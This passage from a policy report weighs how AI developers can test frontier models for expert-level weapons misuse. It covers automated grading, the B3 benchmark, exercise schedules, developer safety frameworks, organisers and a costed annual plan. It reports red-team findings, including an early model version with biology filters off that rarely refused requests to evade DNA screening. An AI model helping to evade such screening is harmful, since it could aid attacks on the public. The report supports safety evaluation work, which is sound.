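The software agrees with the experts on 104 of the 120 items, or 87%. That sounds good, but software that called every handover unusable would agree on 83%. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, is 0.56. AutoRed's developers used another measure, the F1 score, which ignores the items that both sides reject:

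F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of items that both call usable (14), b is the number that only the software calls usable (10) and c is the number that only the experts call usable (6). Here F1 is 28/44, or 0.64.

Whether that is good enough depends partly on how well the experts agree with each other. If kappa between pairs of experts averages 0.6, the software is about as consistent with them as they are with each other, but an average of 0.9 would mean the software isn't ready.

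The six usable handovers that the software rejected are the most serious errors, because a developer could wrongly conclude that the plans would fail. The software accepted 14 of the 20 usable handovers, or 70%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be between 48% and 85%. Narrowing that range to about 10 points either way would take around 80 usable handovers. Most plans in real exercises fail, so experts would have to write many of the usable ones deliberately. For a weapons scenario, that would create a dangerous archive. A task such as crop protection would be safer, but the software might perform differently on the real subject.

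The organisers could also use the software as a filter. Suppose they set it to flag anything doubtful, and it flags 50 items, including 19 of the 20 usable ones. Experts would read 50 items instead of 120 and miss one usable item. Filtering also seems sensible for ARES, where there is far more text than anyone can read.

A check is valid only for the software and the kind of material it covered. When organisers change the grading model, they should run the new one on the same 120 items, which costs almost nothing. A new model under test may write more fluent plans or make subtler mistakes, so experts should score some fresh examples. Scoring thirty would cost $9,000 at the same rates.

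Replacing every human scorer with automated scoring would cut the earlier ten-team budget by under 6%, since scoring accounts for $48,000 of the $848,000 total. The time saved would be more useful, because scoring takes two of the five weeks between the teams' first access to the model and a provisional verdict.

### Tests that cross fields

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, or B3, comes closest to a test that covers several fields and can be rerun. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe its 1,010 open-ended prompts in nine categories, from early planning and production to operational security. They argue that important parts of a biological attack aren't biological, and that existing tests often miss the links between parts. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, supported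 both this benchmark and the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The fund also paid for ARES.

B3 automates the questions but not the scoring. Ackerman and colleagues consider long, open-ended answers unsuitable for automated scoring, so 15 experts in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations rated 942 answers from one model for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them. Each expert rated about 200 to 400 answers. About 10% of the answers crossed the lower of two danger thresholds on safety, accuracy and completeness together, and 1% crossed the higher one.

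At an assumed five minutes per answer, the ratings would have taken 250 to 500 hours and cost $50,000 to $100,000 at $200 an hour. Ackerman and colleagues say this is far less than red teaming needs. The 15 experts could also work whenever they liked, so nobody had to find a week when all of them were free.

When combining ratings, Ackerman and colleagues discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale from the median for that answer. This removes careless ratings, but on a mixed panel it could also remove the score of the one specialist who had noticed a fatal mistake. In their pilot, discarding scores changed the medians by less than 2%. They suggest a Delphi process as an alternative, in which that specialist could explain the objection to the others.

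The experts also rated each answer separately, so B3 would not reveal whether a model's answers about production and delivery were each good but didn't fit together. Organisers could add prompts that include the output of an earlier step and ask whether the next step can use it.

Nobody seems to have published a validation of an automated design on scenarios that cross fields. ARES and *ABC-Bench* concern biology, and Ackerman and colleagues did not compare B3 with the results of a joint team. Researchers could start by giving an automated grader the plans from a finished exercise, such as the five that teams wrote with Mythos 5, and checking whether it finds the same critical gaps as the human reviewers. This could quickly rule out a bad grader, though five plans would be too few to prove that a grader works.

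Researchers would need results from several models to show that an automated test can predict the outcome of joint exercises. With three models, a test with no predictive value would rank them in the same order as the exercises by chance one time in six. With five, that would happen one time in 120, but someone would first have to run comparable joint exercises on all five.

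## How often should full exercises be run, and who should organise them?

A developer could run a full exercise on every major model, on fixed dates with quick tests in between, or only when a quick test or a jump in capability shows a need for one. The illustrative exercise with ten teams of five would cost about $1.65 million with a new scenario and $1.05 million with a reused one. Anthropic launched a leading model every 40 days on average in 2026, so testing each one would take nine exercises a year and cost about $10 million. Two exercises a year would cost about $2.7 million.

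### An exercise for every major model

The case for testing every model is that nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities from those of the last one. A full exercise on the finished model gives a developer the most direct evidence it can get before the public has access. Ten million dollars is also a modest sum for a leading AI company.

Finding enough specialists would be much harder. Nine exercises have 450 places, so the developer would need either 450 different specialists or a new scenario for each exercise. New scenarios would raise the cost to almost $15 million.

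Rushing an exercise also makes its results worse. Anthropic's original safety policy called for evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round three days late, used the extra time to improve elicitation, and in October 2024 lengthened the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Testers who rush usually fail to draw out all that a model can do, so their results tend to make it look safer than it is.

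Some of the nine results would change nothing. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but still gave it the expanded biology safeguards chosen for Mythos 5. An exercise that confirmed this judgment would have left those safeguards in place, and one that contradicted it might have too, because Anthropic plans similar protections for models above the threshold.

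### Exercises on fixed dates

One of the people who ran Active Site's trial has proposed a separate series of in-depth trials, "ideally run every six months", to check the benchmarks that developers run on each release (GovAI, *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*).

Under this plan, every new model still gets the quick tests. Twice a year, organisers also run a human trial with several current models and compare the results with the benchmark scores. If people with a high-scoring model do no better than people without one, a high score is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. If they do much better than the scores suggested, developers should add safeguards at lower scores. The author would eventually run more than two trials a year.

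Participants in Active Site's trial could switch between companies' models, so the trial couldn't show which company needed better safeguards. Organisers could instead give each model its own teams and compare them all with one group that has no model. With five teams per group, testing three companies' models together would take 20 teams, whereas three separate exercises would take 30. The shared exercise would cost $848,000 less and need 50 fewer specialists. However, the companies would have to agree on a date, and that date might fall just before one of them replaces its model.

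The main drawback is the wait for a result. Suppose each 12-week exercise accepts new models until preparations finish at the end of week four. A model submitted just before that deadline has a result eight weeks later, but one submitted just after it has to wait for the next exercise.

| Exercises a year | Average wait | Longest wait | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 weeks | 60 weeks | $1.6 million |
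| 2 | 21 weeks | 34 weeks | $2.7 million |
| 4 | 14.5 weeks | 21 weeks | $4.8 million |

With two exercises a year, Anthropic would typically launch three or four more models during the average wait. Four exercises a year would cost another $2.1 million and shorten that wait by only about a third.

The author also suggests a continuous trial for periods when developers need constant evidence. Organisers would keep recruiting participants and track how they perform as new models come out. If they spread 20 teams over a year, a new team would start about every 18 days, and each Anthropic model would get roughly two teams before the next one came out. Two teams are far too few to measure uplift, but the trial could reveal an obvious new danger within weeks.

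### Exercises when something calls for one

Running a full exercise only after a warning sign saves experts' time for the models most likely to be dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes roughly this approach. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and chooses in advance the score on each test that would indicate possible danger. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI also wants periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, but sets no interval for them.

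Google DeepMind originally used a different trigger. In 2024 it aimed to re-evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning. This trigger works even if the automated tests are poor, but it can miss a jump in capability that comes from better tools or training methods.

OpenAI's approach was tested in 2026. By mid-August, the company suspected that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, the company ran more evaluations and concluded that Astra had reached that level. Astra was the first model to receive that rating.

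A quick second look was possible partly because computers can score many cyber tests. A joint exercise would have taken much longer. If OpenAI had ordered a 12-week exercise on 18 August, it would have received the report on 10 November, more than two months after GPT-6 Astra's launch. Triggered exercises are also harder to staff because nobody has booked the experts in advance.

Relying on triggers may not save many exercises either. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten new models makes a dangerous jump, and that quick tests catch 80% of these jumps but raise a false alarm for 20% of the other models. With nine models a year, the developer would run about 2.3 exercises a year, slightly more than the twice-yearly calendar requires. It would also miss a dangerous model about once every five or six years.

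Those error rates are guesses, and a developer that runs exercises only after an alarm can't find out how many jumps in capability its tests miss. Scheduled exercises can reveal these misses because they include models that raised no alarm. This is probably the strongest reason to run exercises on a schedule even if the triggers seem reliable. Current triggers look unreliable for joint misuse, because the older biology tests are saturated and few tests cover handovers between fields.

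### How firm are the developers' rules?

Anthropic reports on its models both at regular intervals and when it releases new ones. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report on all its public models every three to six months. The company also publishes a system card with each release, explaining how the new model changes the latest risk report. If it considers the new model significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly, it must also publish an extra analysis when it releases the model.

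None of this guarantees a human exercise, because Anthropic may still omit uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier. Omitting them is sensible for a cheaper version of an existing model, but Anthropic has to recognise which models push the frontier before it has done the most thorough tests. A twice-yearly exercise would fit the existing timetable, since its results could go into the next risk report.

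Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said on 18 August that its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI still used the framework's thresholds when it rated Astra two weeks later.

Both companies leave themselves a lot of discretion. OpenAI, for example, promises independent tests of a model's capabilities only if it decides that deeper testing is warranted, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar wording across the industry. It scored 12 developers' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure written commitments, so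 a company may do more or less than its score suggests. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

### Can the developer reverse the release?

Under the calendar proposal, most models reach the public months before a full exercise covers them. The proposal therefore applies only to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. It also doesn't apply if a release could cause intolerable harm before the next exercise, or if that exercise is too far away.

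Being able to withdraw a model is not enough by itself, because some harm can happen before the developer withdraws it or tightens its safeguards. Suppose a model with weak safeguards adds one percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophic attack. Over the average wait of 21 weeks, it would add 0.4 points, which is far too much for an attack that could kill millions. Many people would accept the added risk if it were a thousand times smaller.

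Developers can make the wait safer by starting with strong safeguards and relaxing them only after a reassuring exercise. Anthropic came close to this with Mythos 5.1's biology safeguards. This approach puts a real burden on legitimate biologists, who have to put up with refusals or apply for vetted access, but it means a late result would mostly prolong an inconvenience rather than a danger.

The condition fails for published weights because nobody can recall them, so the full exercise has to happen before release and test the model that will be released. OpenAI's framework treats publishing weights as a change that can require a new assessment. It also suggests that testers fine-tune such models (train them further on chosen material), as an adversary could, so a joint team would need someone who can do this.

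Models with published weights also need a larger safety margin. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model. Suppose a score of 50 is the danger level, and better tools add 4 points every six months. A hosted model that scores 45 today could stay available until the next exercise. A model with published weights that people will use for two years would need to score below 34 today.

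For models that only employees use, the condition mostly holds unless someone steals the weights, because the company can monitor its staff and withdraw the model at any time. But the rules on internal models barely cover chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days if it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, but only for risks from misaligned AI and automated research. An earlier version of the policy, quoted in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, did not limit the type of risk when it described which internal models risk reports would cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with American and European law, covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that result from circumventing oversight.

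OpenAI's more recent *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers could not run a 12-week exercise before every such decision, but the documents could draw on the latest exercise. Organisers could help by including in each scheduled exercise the strongest model that staff already use, even if it has no launch date. The company would then already have a result for that model if it later released it.

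### Who should organise them?

No organiser does well on everything. The ratings below are judgments based on how each kind of organisation works now.

| Organiser | Independence from developers | Classified knowledge | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak | Only through a government | Fastest | The company pays |
| Government institute | Good, but politically exposed | Good | Limited by staffing and voluntary access | Taxpayers pay |
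| Federally funded research centre | Good | Good | Slower, because it adds a step | Taxpayers pay, partly through existing contracts |
| Pooled fund with a standing team | Depends on who controls the money | Poor without a government sponsor | Fast once the team exists | Developers share it |

Developers have the earliest access to their models and can act on a finding the same day. They can also choose what outsiders examine. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI has published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable when a finding describes a way around a safeguard. Letting the company set the agenda is riskier, because topics it leaves out may get no independent attention.

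OpenAI has also invited outsiders to work on its premises, starting with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict-of-interest disclosures, cool-off periods and a way to settle disputes. These groups are assessing alignment, safeguards and monitoring rather than misuse by teams of experts, but a joint exercise could use the same arrangement to give outside organisers early access without sending the model off-site.

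Government institutes can bring in classified knowledge, which some scenarios require. OpenAI accepts that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release. For now, the institutes depend on companies for access and sometimes for publicity. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment tests of the model. The American institute would struggle to run two large exercises a year with its small staff.

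Federally funded research centres are more stable. The Federation of American Scientists points out that their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess. It suggests that outside assessors do the testing and officials make the decision, as in FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services. The centres it names, including MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, have experience in AI and cyber security. A joint exercise would also need chemists and biologists, whom the Energy Department's laboratories could supply.

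A pooled fund would pay for a permanent team that worked for several companies. This may cost less than it sounds, because design and preparation for two exercises a year come to $1 million in the illustrative budget, enough to employ five people for a year at $200,000 each. The team would also improve with practice.

The team's independence would need protection. Anthropic's policy on outside reviewers of its risk reports warns against teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. A team funded only by these companies would not meet that standard. The companies could commit their funding several years ahead, give up any say over topics and publication, and let governments or charities pay part of the budget.

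A pooled team with those protections looks like the best organiser for most exercises. It could work on the developers' premises, and a research centre or national laboratory could supply cleared graders for scenarios that need them. Developers would still run the quick tests, because only they can test every snapshot.

### A plan for one year

Suppose a pooled team runs two full exercises a year for one developer that launches nine models, and each exercise has the same ten teams of five as before. The organisers fix both dates at least six months ahead. If each expert has a 10% chance of dropping out, about five of the 50 will be missing, so the organisers pay ten reserves, two in each specialty, a day's wages to keep the dates free.

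Every new model gets the automated tests and a small human check. For the human check, the organisers prepare 50 one-hour tasks from the last full exercise. In each task, a specialist receives work produced by a colleague in another field and attempts the next step with the new model's help. Two graders spend half an hour on each answer. The specialists must not have seen the tasks before.

This costs about $28,000 per model: $8,000 for computing, $10,000 for the specialists and $10,000 for the graders. If 20% of the answers were usable with the previous model, 50 tasks per model are enough to detect a rise to 50%. Reliably detecting a rise to 40% would take about 78 tasks per model.

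| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| First full exercise, with a new scenario | $1,648,000 |
| Second full exercise, with the same scenario and new teams | $1,048,000 |
| Reserve experts for both exercises | $32,000 |
| Quick tests for nine models | $252,000 |
| **Total before facilities, security and materials** | **$2,980,000** |
| Held back for one unscheduled exercise | $1,064,000 |

The developer should agree in writing, before the year begins, what it will do about each kind of result.

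| Result | What it can trigger | What it can't justify |
|---|---|---|
| Quick tests find nothing unusual | A launch with the current safeguards | Weaker safeguards or published weights |
| Quick tests raise an alarm | A delay, stricter safeguards or an unscheduled full exercise | A firm estimate of uplift |
| Full exercise finds little uplift | Looser safeguards on the tested model | The same treatment for a clearly more capable model |
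| Full exercise finds serious uplift | Stricter safeguards or withdrawal, and a lower alarm level for quick tests | Waiting for the next scheduled exercise before acting |

Quick tests can lead to changes in a model even shortly before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment that began on 26 October, 22 days before the model's launch, and produced its first findings after four days. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version of the model had rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the change strengthened a second layer of protection. The tests could not show whether a team of experts would have gained anything from the answers.

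Anthropic's 2026 releases show why the plan needs money for an unscheduled exercise. If full exercises had begun on 5 January and 6 July, the first could have tested a snapshot of Opus 4.6 and reported on 29 March. Mythos Preview reached its first outside users in early April. Without an unscheduled exercise, there would have been no results for a model of that class until the second exercise reported on 27 September, over three months after Fable 5 became public.

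An unscheduled exercise that began in early April would have finished around the end of June, three weeks after Fable 5's launch. A permanent team that already had the scenario, set-up and reserve experts ready might have skipped most of the four weeks of preparation and reported in the first days of June, early enough for Anthropic to change the safeguards before the public got access.
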